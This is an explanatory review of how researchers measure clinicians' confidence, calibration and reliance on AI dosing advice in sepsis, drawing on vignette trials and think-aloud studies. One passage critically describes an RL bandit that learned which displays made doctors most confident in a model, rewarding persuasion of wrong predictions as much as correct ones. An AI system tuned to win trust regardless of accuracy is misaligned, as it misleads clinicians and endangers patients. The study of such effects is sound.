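The Brier score combines calibration with the ability to tell right decisions from wrong ones. For each decision, take the clinician's stated confidence f, subtract c (1 if the decision was right, 0 if it was wrong), and square the result. The Brier score is the average:

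Brier score = Σ(f − c)² ÷ N

where N is the number of decisions. Lower is better, and 0 is perfect.

Suppose a clinician gets 60 of 100 decisions right and states a confidence of 0.6 every time. Each right decision adds (0.6 − 1)² = 0.16 and each wrong one adds 0.6² = 0.36, so the score is (60 × 0.16 + 40 × 0.36) ÷ 100 = 0.24. If an explanation raises the clinician's confidence to 0.8 for every decision without changing any of the decisions, the score worsens to (60 × 0.04 + 40 × 0.64) ÷ 100 = 0.28. If a different explanation leaves the clinician 0.9 confident in the right decisions and 0.3 confident in the wrong ones, the score improves to (60 × 0.01 + 40 × 0.09) ÷ 100 = 0.042.

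Fleming and Lau split the Brier score into three parts, O + C − R. O depends only on how often the clinician is right (here 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24 in every case). C is the calibration error, the average squared gap between each confidence level and the accuracy of the decisions made at that level. R is the resolution, which grows as right and wrong decisions separate into different confidence levels.

| Stated confidence | Average confidence | C | R | Brier score |
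|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 throughout | 0.60 | 0 | 0 | 0.24 |
| 0.8 throughout | 0.80 | 0.04 | 0 | 0.28 |
| 0.9 when right, 0.3 when wrong | 0.66 | 0.042 | 0.24 | 0.042 |

In the calibration column, the clinician who is 0.9 confident when right and 0.3 when wrong has a slightly larger error than the one who is 0.8 confident about everything. Every decision made at 0.9 was right, so 0.9 was too low, and every decision made at 0.3 was wrong, so 0.3 was too high. A researcher who reported only calibration would therefore prefer the explanation that merely reassures clinicians. A clinician who says 0.6 every time is perfectly calibrated, but that confidence doesn't help identify the 40 wrong decisions.

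### Being surer when right than when wrong

Metacognitive sensitivity is Fleming and Lau's term for the ability to be more confident when right than when wrong. It matters in clinical care because doubt can lead a physician to phone a senior colleague or go back to the patient before changing a dose. An explanation that creates doubt about right decisions, or removes doubt about wrong ones, makes physicians less likely to take these steps when they should.

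One way to measure sensitivity is the area under the type 2 ROC curve, which is the probability that a clinician was more confident in a randomly chosen right decision than in a randomly chosen wrong one, counting ties as half. A value of 0.5 means that confidence does not distinguish right decisions from wrong ones, and 1 means that it separates them perfectly. The measure works with any rating scale, including 1 to 7, and a general tendency to give high or low ratings does not distort it.

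A Brier score can hide good sensitivity. In another of Fleming and Lau's examples, a person gets 60% of general knowledge questions right, and states 90% confidence in every right answer and 80% in every wrong one. The Brier score is 0.262, worse than the 0.24 the person would get by stating 60% every time. But the sensitivity is perfect, and anyone who knew this person's habits could take "80%" to mean the answer is wrong. It therefore makes sense to report sensitivity and the over–under index alongside the Brier score.

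A trial in medical education shows why an average is not enough. Roemer, Schlicker and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology*, gave 68 students three written cases to diagnose. Half could use ChatGPT-4o, a language model rather than an RL treatment system, and they chose the correct diagnosis 77.5% of the time, compared with 32.4% for the others. Their over–under index was −0.07, close to the ideal of zero, while the other students' index was 0.28, which indicates overconfidence.

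Roemer and colleagues found that higher confidence went with more correct diagnoses only among the students without the model. Among those who had used it, confidence and accuracy were almost unrelated, although the same students' confidence had predicted their accuracy beforehand. The study was small, and the before-and-after comparison is too imprecise to rule out that some of the relationship remained. Even so, the students' confidence gave little indication of which diagnoses were wrong, and the index was near perfect because it compared average confidence (70%) with average accuracy (77.5%).

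*Cognitive Performance Under AI Advice*, a non-clinical test of organizational decisions, found something similar. When the AI was right, people were right 53% of the time and their confidence averaged 63%. When the AI was wrong but expressed high confidence, they were right 40% of the time and their confidence again averaged 63%. The comparison is only descriptive, because the scenarios with right advice were different from those with wrong advice.

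Sensitivity has a drawback too, because it depends on how hard the task is. The same person will seem better at spotting their own errors on easy cases, so an explanation that makes decisions easier could seem to improve clinicians' ability to spot their errors. Fleming and Lau recommend correcting for this by dividing meta-d′, the sensitivity implied by the confidence ratings, by d′, the sensitivity of the decisions. A ratio of 0.7 means that 30% of the evidence behind the decisions was not reflected in the confidence ratings. The method suits tasks with two possible answers, so a sepsis researcher could apply it more easily to "safe or unsafe?" than to a choice among 25 dose combinations.

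### Before and after the advice

Researchers can measure whether advice changed a clinician's confidence by recording that confidence before and after the advice. In *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*, each physician assessed a simulated patient, chose hourly doses of fluid and vasopressor, and rated their confidence in those doses from 1 to 10. The physician then saw the AI's recommendation and an explanation, chose both doses again, and gave a new confidence rating. Psychologists call this arrangement a judge–advisor system.

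The design measures the change in confidence as the difference between two ratings, instead of relying on clinicians' own sense of the effect, and it shows what the clinician would have done alone. However, some people change their minds simply because they look at a case twice, so the study needs a comparison group that reconsiders without advice. Committing to a dose before seeing the advice may also make physicians think harder than they would on a ward where the recommendation is already on the screen.

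When the decision is a number, such as a dose, researchers can calculate how far the clinician moved toward the AI:

weight of advice = (final − initial) ÷ (advice − initial)

Suppose a physician plans to give the woman 100 ml of fluid an hour, the AI recommends 300 ml, and the physician settles on 150 ml. The weight of advice is (150 − 100) ÷ (300 − 100) = 0.25. It would be 0 if the physician stayed at 100 ml and 1 if the physician moved to 300 ml.

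*A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making* (Bailey, Leon and colleagues, 2022) combined 129 datasets from 17,296 people, most of whom did non-medical tasks. People moved their judgments 32% of the way toward the advice when the advisor's description suggested poor advice, 37% when the description was neutral and 48% when the advisor sounded expert. Of the factors examined, which included age, gender and culture, only these signs of quality independently predicted how much weight people gave the advice.

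That is a concern for explanations, because a detailed chart can make a system look expert whether or not this particular recommendation is sound. How researchers introduce the AI may also matter. In the simulated intensive care study, they told physicians that it had passed several retrospective tests but had not yet been tested prospectively. A more favorable introduction might have produced larger shifts with the same explanations.

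Bailey and colleagues consider a weight of 0.5 rational when two estimates are independent and well intentioned, since averaging usually cancels some of the error. But the right weight for dangerous advice is 0, so researchers should look for a high weight for sound advice and a low one for harmful advice. In the simulation, the weight did not differ significantly between safe and unsafe recommendations.

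An average weight can also be misleading. Suppose four physicians all start at 100 ml and the AI recommends 300 ml. The average weight is 0.25 if all four move to 150 ml, but also if three stay at 100 ml and one moves to 300 ml. In the second case, one patient receives the full 300 ml. Love and colleagues cite earlier research in which people's weights clustered at 0, 0.5 and 1, and recommend plotting every weight. In their own experiment, in which people judged the proportions of colored dots, a simple averaging rule best described most participants.

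A low weight also doesn't always mean a small change in dose. If the AI recommends 1,100 ml and the physician raises the dose from 100 ml to 200 ml, the weight is only 0.1, but the dose rises twice as much as in the first example. Researchers should therefore also report the change in ml.

Sometimes there is no usable weight. *Belief Revision and Delusions*, a study of how patients with schizophrenia take advice, excluded first answers that already equaled the advice, because keeping one's own view and following the advisor then look the same. It also treats final answers outside the range between the first answer and the advice as a problem. For treatment explanations, the cases where the first answer matches the advice may be some of the most interesting, because a physician whose dose already matches a harmful recommendation may become more confident in it after seeing the AI agree, and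 only the confidence ratings would show this.

### Overreliance and underreliance

Researchers usually measure overreliance as the share of the AI's wrong recommendations that people followed, and underreliance as the share of its right recommendations that they rejected.

The measured rate of overreliance depends heavily on the denominator. In the trial by Roemer and colleagues, the language model's main suggestion was wrong in 29 of 102 diagnoses, and the researchers counted overreliance in eight of those 29, or 28%. Dividing by all 102 diagnoses would give only 8%. Underreliance was 11%, or eight of the 73 diagnoses in which the model was right.

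Researchers also need to know what a student answered before using the model, because otherwise they can't tell whether the model misled the student or the student would have made the same mistake alone. In one case, a 20-year-old woman had rheumatoid arthritis, and 73.5% of the students in that group diagnosed her correctly before using the model. The model usually suggested juvenile idiopathic arthritis, and afterward only 52.9% were correct. The number who chose the juvenile disease rose from one to 13. The total of eight therefore looks low, perhaps because the researchers counted only students who gave up a correct diagnosis.

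The definitions are harder to apply when the advice is a dose. A physician who moves a quarter of the way toward a dangerous dose has only partly followed the advice. Underreliance is even harder to judge because several doses may be reasonable for the same patient, so a physician who turns down a safe recommendation in favor of another safe dose has not made an error.

Ma and colleagues argue that overconfident people may dismiss good advice (underreliance) and underconfident people may accept bad advice (overreliance). In their experiment, members of the public predicted people's incomes. Calibrating the participants' confidence reduced underreliance and improved performance, but did not reduce overreliance.

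Two of the methods tested brought confidence closer to accuracy. One prompted people to think the opposite, which they found more mentally demanding and liked less, so a researcher judging it by cognitive load would probably have discarded it. The other gave people feedback on how well calibrated their confidence was, which sepsis researchers could offer only for cases with an agreed answer.

Calibrating trust in the AI is a separate task from calibrating confidence in oneself. *Facilitating Trust Calibration in Artificial Intelligence–Driven Diagnostic Decision Support Systems*, a study of 20 physicians in Japan, scored whether the physicians in one group judged the AI correctly in each case. They did so in 61.5% of cases. When they judged the AI correctly, they diagnosed the patient correctly 54.5% of the time, compared with 20.8% when they misjudged it. But judging the AI did not improve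 their overall diagnostic accuracy, which was 41.5%, against 46% in the control group, a difference that could easily be chance.

### When nobody knows the right treatment

Every measure described so far, except the weight of advice, depends on knowing whether a decision was right. For most sepsis doses the right answer is unknown, so researchers have to use a substitute for it.

The usual standard for judging whether confidence is justified is an expert panel, such as the five critical care physicians whose ratings Sivaraman and colleagues used in their 2026 sepsis experiment. Because these ratings reflect current opinion, clinicians who followed an RL system's advice and chose a better treatment than the experts would have chosen would score badly, and any confidence they had in it would count as overconfidence. A looser standard is the majority choice of senior physicians. In the 2023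 study, clinicians working without AI matched that choice only 63% of the time.

The wording of the confidence question also has to match the panel's standard for a correct answer. A physician who is 90% sure that a dose is reasonable may be only 40% sure that it is the best one available. If the researchers ask "how confident are you?" and count only the panel's top-rated options as correct, this physician may answer 90% and look badly overconfident because the question didn't specify which judgment it meant.

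Another substitute is to use doses that almost everyone would agree are unsafe. The researchers in the simulated intensive care study created recommendations with extreme over- or underdosing and had specialists check that the scenarios were credible. Researchers could ask physicians how sure they are that a recommendation is unsafe, and compare their answers with the agreed labels using a Brier score. This is probably the best available test of whether an explanation helps clinicians catch dangerous advice.

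But it does not cover the many doses that are neither clearly safe nor clearly dangerous. Extreme errors are also easier to spot, and the researchers acknowledge that their definition may have overstated how well physicians stop unsafe advice. They also accept that the labels are partly subjective, since a dose that is wrong for most patients could suit an unusual one. They suggest basing such labels on expert panels, legal documents that indicate which decisions could make a doctor liable, or both.

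Later outcomes, such as survival, matter most to patients and do not depend on anyone's opinion, but researchers can rarely attribute them to a single decision. Case difficulty also confounds the link between confidence and outcomes, because physicians are likely to feel surer about straightforward patients, who are also more likely to survive. Confident decisions would then precede better outcomes even if the physicians had no idea which doses were right. Estimating outcomes from past records instead has all the difficulties of off-policy evaluation.

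### Using RL to raise confidence

In an early experiment, reported in *What is Interpretable?*, Lahav, Mastronarde and van der Schaar (2018) used RL to learn which information about a medical AI would make doctors most confident in it. The medical AI was a neural network, trained on data from 30,389 patients, that predicted whether patients with heart failure would die within a year. The network did not recommend treatment, and the researchers used RL only to choose what to show the doctors.

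The researchers treated the problem as a multi-armed bandit, named after a gambler choosing among slot machines with unknown payouts. Each "machine" was a sequence of information, such as the model's accuracy followed by a simplified decision tree. The payout was the doctor's rating of confidence in the model from 1 to 5, which the researchers rescaled to run from 0 to 1. Their algorithm, UCB1, keeps choosing the sequence with the highest value of

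average rating so far + √(2 ln n ÷ k)

where n is the total number of ratings and k is the number for that sequence. The second term is a bonus for sequences that few doctors have seen, so that one unlucky low rating does not rule out a good sequence for ever.

Fourteen doctors took part, and 30 machine learning experts predicted how an average doctor would respond. The experts expected doctors to be most confident after seeing everything except the model's methodology, but the doctors gave higher ratings to four other sequences. The longest sequence produced lower confidence than some shorter ones, which Lahav and colleagues attributed to information overload. They say they needed more participants for statistically significant results. The sample was so small that, with 14 ratings in total, the formula would give a sequence rated by two doctors a bonus of √(2 × 2.64 ÷ 2) = 1.62, which is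 larger than the whole rating scale.

Lahav and colleagues aimed at confidence because doctors will not use a model they distrust, however accurate or understandable it is. Their experiment did show that developers are poor at guessing what doctors will find convincing. But a display received the same reward for persuading doctors to believe a wrong prediction as for persuading them to believe a correct one. Complete confidence in the model was never justified, because given one patient who died and one who survived, it would have assigned the higher risk to the patient who died only about 73% of the time.

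The researchers also selected information for its effect on trust. Before the experiment, they consulted three doctors and dropped items that seemed unlikely to increase trust, which could exclude the items that reveal a model's weaknesses. Doctors' confidence rose only slightly when the system showed them whether the patient had actually survived, and so whether the prediction was correct. It rose much more when they could change a patient's details and watch the risk score change. An algorithm that learned from these ratings would favor the interactive display over evidence of whether the model was right.

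The same thing would happen with decision confidence. In the earlier example of 100 decisions, an algorithm that maximized average confidence would choose the explanation that produces 0.8 throughout over the one that produces 0.9 for right decisions and 0.3 for wrong ones, which averages only 0.66. Rewarding a low Brier score would reverse the choice. Lahav and colleagues could have built such a reward, since their records showed which patients survived the year. For a sepsis dose, researchers would first have to choose a stand-in for the right answer, such as an expert panel or a set of doses agreed to be unsafe.

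## Randomised case experiments with sepsis advice

In two randomized experiments, intensive care physicians treated written sepsis cases with and without computer advice. The 2023 experiment tested the AI Clinician with and without an explanation. It had no proxy for the correct dose, so it shows how far the advice moved doctors' doses but not whether the new doses were better. In the 2026 experiment, experts rated every treatment in advance, so the researchers could check whether decisions improved. But this experiment tested a different kind of model and varied the format of the advice, not the explanation.

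### How far advice moves a dose

*Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making* (Nagendran, Festor and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment in which 86 intensive care doctors each worked through 16 cases on a computer, the first four for practice. For each case, the doctor set the doses of fluid and vasopressor for the next hour.

The cases came from 24 real patients in MIMIC-III. The researchers chose 12 to cover every combination of agreement and disagreement between the AI's two doses and the doses each patient's own clinicians had given. The other 12 were less sick and more typical of the database.

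Every doctor saw some cases with only patient data and others with one of three additions: a chart of the doses that clinicians had given to patients in the same state, the AI's recommended doses, or the AI's doses with a feature importance explanation. Different doctors saw the same patient under different conditions, so the researchers could compare the doctors' doses for that patient.

| What the doctor saw | Shift in fluid (ml/hour) | Shift in vasopressor (mcg/kg/min) | Time per case |
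|---|---|---|---|
| Patient data only | – | – | 83 seconds |
| Peers' doses | 70 (p = 0.872) | 0.04 (p = 0.201) | 83 seconds |
| AI's doses | 90 (p = 0.002) | 0.05 (p = 0.010) | 79 seconds |
| AI's doses with explanation | 85 (p = 0.007) | 0.05 (p = 0.002) | 83 seconds |

The p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the addition had no effect. Researchers usually call a result significant when its p-value is below 0.05. By that standard, the AI's advice changed both doses, but adding the explanation made no further difference.

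Nagendran and colleagues also conclude that the AI influenced doctors more than their peers did. The evidence for this is weaker, because the p-values compare each advice condition with the no-advice condition, not the AI with the peers. As the researchers acknowledge, the AI's and the peers' doses also differed in size, so the AI may simply have recommended bigger changes.

The shift also ignores the direction of the change. Suppose doctors without advice give a patient 100 ml an hour on average and the AI recommends 200 ml. The shift is 50 ml whether doctors who see the advice go up to 150 ml or distrust it and go down to 50 ml. Because the shift can't be negative, chance differences between groups of doctors will push it up, so part of the 90 ml would probably appear even if nobody had read the advice.

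The experiment also cannot show how many doctors changed their minds, because each doctor chose doses for a patient only once. *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care* recorded doses before and after the advice, and physicians changed at least one dose in 46% of trials.

Doctors' doses also became more varied when the recommended dose was higher than they would have given unaided, and more alike when it was lower. This happened whether the recommendation was the AI's dose or their peers'. It is possibly because some doctors follow a high recommendation and others refuse it, while a low one leaves little room to disagree, since no dose can be less than zero. A hospital that adopts such a system to make care more consistent could therefore make it less consistent for some patients.

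### An explanation that changed nothing

The explanation was weak. The researchers listed the patient's five measurements that were closest to the average for patients in the same state, reasoning that the AI's advice applies best to a patient who is typical of the group. But a measurement can be close to average and have nothing to do with the treatment. If the patient's sodium matched the group's average exactly, sodium would top the list, even if her blood pressure were the only reason to give a vasopressor. Several doctors commented that the listed measurements did not seem physiologically plausible.

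The result is therefore weak evidence about other types of explanation, such as predicted mortality or ranked alternatives. Nagendran and colleagues suggest two further reasons for the lack of effect. Seeing the AI's dose alone may have led doctors to change their own doses as much as they were willing to, or doctors may have tired of repeated decisions and begun using or ignoring the explanation out of habit. The researchers did not record whether doctors looked at the explanation.

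The explanation did well on decision time, adding an average of four seconds compared with showing doctors the AI's doses alone, and the differences between conditions were not significant. But it had no measurable effect on the doses they chose, so it may have added little time because doctors didn't use it.

The explanation may also have helped in a way the experiment could not detect. If it led doctors to follow sound advice more closely and harmful advice less closely, the two effects could cancel out in an average shift.

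### What doctors said and what they did

After the cases, doctors rated the usefulness of the explanations on a scale from 1 to 5. The average rating was 2.22 among doctors in training and 1.97 among senior doctors. These ratings did not correlate with how closely the doctors had followed the explained advice, and Nagendran and colleagues conclude that self-reports may be a poor way to evaluate explanations.

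They are right that a usefulness rating isn't evidence that an explanation changed anyone's behavior. But the lack of a correlation doesn't show that doctors were wrong about what they found useful. A doctor might find an explanation useful because it showed that a recommendation made no sense, and then follow the advice less. The finding also applies less to workload questionnaires, in which doctors report effort they have just experienced.

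Doctors who were more enthusiastic about AI before the experiment did not follow its doses significantly more closely either. More experienced doctors chose vasopressor doses very slightly closer to the AI's (correlation 0.086, p = 0.047), but the researchers did not correct for the number of tests they ran, and they reasonably treat this as no association.

Doctors also rated how important two kinds of evidence would be to their use of an AI system. Randomised trials averaged 3.33 out of 5 and observational evidence 3.01, a small but statistically significant difference (p = 0.011). Almost all the evidence for RL in sepsis is observational. If the ratings reflect how doctors would weigh actual results, many would overrate retrospective evaluations by giving them nearly as much credit as trials.

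Doctors in training rated seeing the peers' doses and the AI's doses together as more useful than senior doctors did (2.98 versus 2.39). No one in the experiment saw that combination, so its effect on prescribing is unknown.

### A model that does worse in complex cases

The model that Sivaraman and colleagues tested in 2026 finds the 100 past patients most similar to the current one, groups them by which of 12 treatments they received, and recommends the treatment with the lowest death rate, though some of these rates are based on very few people. Unlike the AI Clinician, it is not an RL policy and does not estimate the value of later decisions. Its output looks much the same to the physician, though, so the experiment is good evidence of how physicians respond to this kind of advice, but not of how often an RL system would be wrong.

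Before involving physicians, the researchers tested the model on the records of 6,928 patients using weighted importance sampling, a common method in RL. The model scored better than clinicians overall, but not among patients whose viable treatments varied widely or those with abnormal results in at least five body systems, such as the heart, kidneys and liver. For the latter group, it scored 2.98 points below clinicians, and its performance relative to clinicians was 6 points worse than among other patients.

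Severity of illness alone did not have this effect. Among patients with the highest organ failure scores, the recommendations were still 2.37 points ahead, about the same as for the other patients. The model seems to have performed worse when a patient's problems pointed toward different treatments.

These estimates have the usual weaknesses of off-policy evaluation, and the model may have done worse than clinicians in each complex group by chance. But the experiment gave a similar result by a different standard. In its six complex cases, physicians would have chosen a top-rated treatment 31.8% of the time if they had always followed the single recommendation, compared with 47.1% for physicians without advice.

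This is awkward for developers because physicians most want help with complex cases. In simple cases, they can already follow guidelines, and even correct advice makes little difference.

### One recommendation, several options or a list to avoid

The experiment included 228 US critical care physicians, of whom 92% had worked in intensive care for at least five years. Each treated four randomly chosen cases out of six and could then treat the other two. The researchers randomly assigned each physician to one of three advice formats and withheld the advice in one case for comparison.

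The formats were a single recommended treatment, two or three options to consider, and one to three options to avoid. All three came from the same mortality estimates. Sivaraman and colleagues expected the less prescriptive formats to protect physicians from bad advice by leaving more of the decision to them.

Five critical care specialists had rated each of the 14 to 16 possible treatments for each case from 1 (most likely to harm the patient) to 7 (most likely to help), without seeing the AI's output. When their ratings for a treatment differed by more than three points, which happened for 28 of the 88 treatments, they discussed it and agreed on a score. A physician's choice counted as optimal if it had the highest score for that case, and one to four treatments per case qualified.

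| Advice | Optimal choices | If physicians had always followed the advice |
|---|---|---|
| None | 47.1% | – |
| One recommended treatment | 56.3% | 31.8% |
| Options to consider | 47.9% | 31.2% |
| Options to avoid | 42.9% | 43.2% |

Only one difference between the observed rates was significant. After adjusting for the case and the physician, the odds of an optimal choice were about twice as high with a single recommendation as with options to avoid (p = 0.002). The single recommendation did not do significantly better than options to consider (p = 0.14). No format did significantly better than no advice, though the single recommendation came closest (p = 0.077).

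The result looks stronger in some analyses than in others. The researchers had registered a plan to compare scores on the full seven-point scale, but switched to optimal choices because they are easier to interpret. Under the original plan, the single recommendation's advantage over options to avoid was barely significant (p = 0.049), and its advantage over no advice was smaller. When they instead counted any treatment that scored at least 6 as good enough and adjusted for the quality of the advice, the single recommendation did beat no advice (p = 0.008). One favorable result among several analyses justifies a larger study, but it doesn't establish that the advice helps.

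Sivaraman and colleagues emphasize the gap between 56.3% and 31.8%, and describe physicians as overcoming poor advice. The gap shows that physicians were not accepting whatever the AI recommended. But 31.8% is a simulated figure for physicians who never use their own judgment, so it is easy to exceed. A hospital deciding whether to buy the system would want to know how much it adds to physicians' own judgment. The best estimate is nine percentage points, which could be due to chance.

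The poor results for options to consider seem to conflict with a trial outside AI. In *Multiple Suggested Care Alternatives and Decision-Making of Primary Care Physicians*, Altinger, Maher and colleagues (2025) gave 402 US doctors two cases in which the patient already had a treatment plan. Doctors who saw one alternative switched to it 44% of the time, while those who saw two or more switched to one of them 62% of the time.

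But the alternatives in that trial were all anti-inflammatory drugs with similar risks and benefits, selected because any of them would be suitable. The sepsis options sometimes contradicted each other, and some were poor. One physician wrote that it was "frustrating to get opposing recommendations with similar confidence". Offering more options can encourage doctors to change course, but whether that helps patients depends on how good the options are.

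### Advice adaptation

To see what physicians did with the advice, the researchers placed the treatments on a grid, with fluid decisions on one axis and vasopressor decisions on the other. The example below shows how the researchers would classify each choice if the AI recommended no fluid and one vasopressor.

| | Diuretic (removes fluid) | No fluid | Up to 1 liter | More than 1 liter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
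| No vasopressor | Other | Adjacent | Other | Other |
| One vasopressor | Adjacent | Recommended | Adjacent | Other |
| Several vasopressors | Other | Adjacent | Other | Other |

Sivaraman and colleagues use "advice adaptation" to mean that a physician adjusts a recommendation into a different plan instead of accepting or ignoring it. An adjacent plan matches the recommendation on either fluids or vasopressors and is one step away on the other. Physicians tended to accept the AI's fluid decision and change its vasopressor decision.

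In one case, Deborah Walker (a pseudonym), a 64-year-old woman with pneumonia, was on a ventilator and already receiving norepinephrine, and her blood pressure had fallen to 80/45. Physicians who saw the AI's recommendation were 18 percentage points more likely than unaided physicians to add a second vasopressor and withhold fluid. This treatment was next to the AI's recommendation on the grid but did not match it.

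Across all cases, 26.8% of decisions with a single recommendation matched it exactly, compared with 8.0% of unaided decisions. This rise was not significantly smaller when the advice was poor, which suggests some overreliance. The share of adjacent plans, however, depended on the quality of the advice:

| Quality of the recommendation | Adjacent plans without AI | Adjacent plans with AI |
|---|---|---|
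| Good | 48.7% | 21.3% |
| Poor | 25.5% | 38.8% |

The increase for poor advice was not significant by itself (p = 0.09), but the difference between the two patterns was (p < 0.001). When the advice was poor, adjacent plans were much more likely to be optimal than plans further away. Sivaraman and colleagues infer that an unexpected recommendation led physicians to reconsider the case and move their plans partway toward the recommendation.

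Physicians could produce much of this pattern, which the researchers describe as selective, without judging the advice at all. They might all move one square toward the recommended plan. When the advice is good, about half already favor an adjacent plan, so one step would take them onto the recommended plan and the adjacent share would fall. When the advice is poor, most start further away, so one step would take many of them to an adjacent plan and that share would rise. This resembles the averaging that Love and colleagues found when people judged colored dots. It can't be the whole explanation, because it also predicts a clearly larger rise in exact matches for good advice than for poor advice, and the researchers found no significant difference.

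In these cases, a step toward poor advice often led to a good treatment because the best plan happened to be close to the recommended one. If the AI recommended a dangerous dose and the best treatment were on the opposite side of the grid, a step toward the recommendation would make the patient's care worse. The published rates suggest that the recommendation was poor in about four of the six cases, which is too few to show that adaptation usually helps. A better test would include cases where the best plan is far from the AI's.

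The two other formats showed clearer signs of overreliance. When the options to consider were poor, 17.8% of decisions matched one of them, compared with 1.8% of unaided decisions. When the AI warned against a good treatment, the share choosing it fell from 15.5% to 4.1%. The second result is a particular concern because it shows that listing options to avoid can steer physicians away from the right treatment, even though this format might seem the safest since it doesn't recommend any treatment.

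### Did some formats take more effort?

Sivaraman and colleagues suggest that the single recommendation worked best because it was simple, so physicians could give more mental effort to the patient. They did not measure workload, and the idea comes mainly from written comments by 158 of the physicians. Eight of them complained that the advice added to their burden. Three of the eight had seen options to consider, five had seen options to avoid, and none had seen the single recommendation.

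Eight complaints are weak evidence, and the usability ratings do not support them, since physicians rated all three formats about equally (p = 0.275). The median decision took 106 seconds, but the researchers do not report whether decision time differed between formats.

Other responses suggest that the single recommendation increased a different kind of effort. Of the seven physicians who wrote that the AI made them think harder about the patient or reassess the case, five had seen the single recommendation. Physicians shown the single recommendation were also more likely to report that the AI had made them second-guess their plan (p = 0.019). One explained, "I felt like someone else was watching over me judging my decision."

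If both accounts are right, the single recommendation lowered extraneous load but led clinicians to put more effort into the case, so the format with the best decisions might not have had the lowest NASA-TLX score.

The remark about being watched also suggests that physicians may have improved because they felt observed, whatever the AI recommended. A future study could test this by telling some physicians that a system will compare their choice with its own recommendation, which they would not see.

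The only explanation in the single-recommendation display was a brief note that similar patients who received the treatment had the lowest mortality. A causal explanation of the advice was among the most common requests in the comments. It came from 23 physicians, split almost equally across the three formats, and another 13 wanted references to the medical literature. A model that compares death rates among similar patients cannot establish cause because of confounding, so a more detailed display of the same comparison would probably not have satisfied these physicians.

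Neither experiment used a workload scale or reported how confident physicians were in each decision. The results show how the advice affected physicians' choices, but not whether physicians were more confident in good choices than in bad ones.

### What written cases can and cannot show

The main strength of both experiments is randomization. Bianchini, Pereira and colleagues (2026), in *Surveys in clinical research*, explain that randomly assigning people to versions of a question lets researchers attribute differences in the answers to the version. On a ward, physicians might consult the AI only for their most difficult patients, so decisions made with it could look worse even if it helped. Written cases avoid this and let researchers show physicians bad advice without endangering anyone.

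Doctors may not treat patients as they treat vignettes. In *Assessing Complex Emergency Management with Clinical Case-Vignettes*, Rousseau, Rozenberg and Ravaud (2015) tested this with severe bleeding after childbirth, which, like sepsis, requires several decisions in quick succession. They gave 30 French obstetricians four vignettes each. Two were based on patients the obstetrician had treated at least a year earlier, with identifying details changed, and two on other obstetricians' patients.

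The obstetricians chose the same final treatment on paper as in real life 82% of the time for their own former patients. They matched the original decision only 48% of the time for other obstetricians' patients, so a shared way of treating this emergency does not fully explain the higher figure. Memory is also an unlikely explanation, because only one of the 30 correctly picked out both of their own cases, and about five would have done so by guessing.

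In five of the mismatches, the obstetrician had performed a hysterectomy immediately in real life but chose to try something else first in the vignette. Rousseau and colleagues point out that a vignette cannot reproduce the urgency and stress of the emergency, and that doctors may give the answer they think guidelines favor. Sepsis vignettes probably have the same weakness. A physician with 106 seconds and no other patients can consider an AI's suggestion more calmly than one whose patient's blood pressure is dropping.

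Vignettes also show only one moment in a treatment that physicians normally adjust as they go. Physicians often give some fluid, see how the patient responds and then decide on a vasopressor. The 2026 experiment therefore let them choose from a few conditional plans, such as giving less than a liter of fluid and starting a vasopressor if it did not work. The AI could not recommend these because they were not among its 12 treatments. In the case of a woman with a kidney infection, physicians who saw its single recommendation were 24 percentage points more likely to choose a conditional plan.

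Written cases can give physicians some of the information they need. Munroe, Weinstein and colleagues (2024) surveyed 550 US critical care clinicians for *Understanding How Clinicians Personalize Fluid and Vasopressor Decisions in Early Sepsis Management* and found that the amount of fluid a patient had already received influenced their choices more than any other factor, including breathing and the trend in lactate. A vignette can state that amount exactly, but it doesn't let a physician examine the patient. In the 2026 experiment, 22 physicians commented that bedside assessment and other context would affect their decision. Participants may have relied on the AI more than they would on a ward because they had less information of their own.

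The samples also limit the results. Nagendran and colleagues recruited whichever doctors were available, and most of the US physicians worked at universities and had agreed to take part in a study about AI. The small number of patient cases may be a greater limit. Recruiting another thousand physicians would give a more precise estimate for the same six cases, but it would not show how physicians respond when the AI makes a different kind of mistake. Four of the six cases came from the earlier think-aloud study by Sivaraman, Tong and colleagues (2026), *Intelligent Reasoning Cues*.

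*Evaluating AI-based comprehensive clinical decision support for sepsis and ARDS* (Angeli Gazola, Bishop and colleagues, 2025) describes the protocol for a larger case experiment with a different aim. In it, 350 critical care clinicians will each review nine patients with sepsis and acute respiratory distress syndrome, a severe form of lung failure. Each case comes with a treatment plan from either an AI system or the patient's real clinicians, and the main question is whether participants can tell which.

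If participants cannot tell the AI's plans from clinicians' plans, the researchers would treat this as a sign that the AI is safe and appropriate. It would at least suggest that the AI's plans contain no obvious blunders. But a system that copied clinicians' common mistakes would pass this test, and one that found a better treatment might fail it. Participants will also rate the safety of each plan, which is closer to what a hospital needs to know. The protocol also measures confidence, but about whether a plan came from a person or a machine, not whether it is right for the patient.

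## Think-aloud and interview studies

The two randomized experiments recorded which treatments physicians chose, but little about how they decided. Other researchers have asked clinicians to think aloud while they decide, or interviewed them about the advice. These studies are small, and they are better at showing why clinicians accept or reject advice than how often they do.

### Talking while deciding

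In a think-aloud study, participants say whatever passes through their minds as they work. Ericsson and Simon argued in *Verbal Reports as Data* that these participants report what they are attending to in short-term memory. On this theory, speaking changes their thinking only if the instructions make them talk about something they would otherwise have ignored.

The instructions matter because a researcher who keeps asking "why did you do that?" may prompt reasoning that would not otherwise have happened. In *Examining explainable clinical decision support systems with think aloud protocols*, Anjara, Janik and colleagues (2023) had oncologists practice by talking through which shoes to wear that morning. "It is raining outside, so I should not wear white shoes" counted as a thought. Explaining why they had picked the brown pair did not, because it analyzed a decision they had already made.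 The meta-analysis *Do procedures for verbal reporting of thinking have to be reactive?* also distinguishes plain thinking aloud from requests for an explanation.

In research on explanations, thinking aloud can show whether a clinician noticed a chart, what they compared it with and which part they disbelieved. But it misses automatic thinking, since a specialist who recognizes septic shock at a glance may have no steps to report. Anjara and colleagues also warn that a demanding task can use up the mental capacity people need for speaking, so a clinician may go quiet when the task is hardest.

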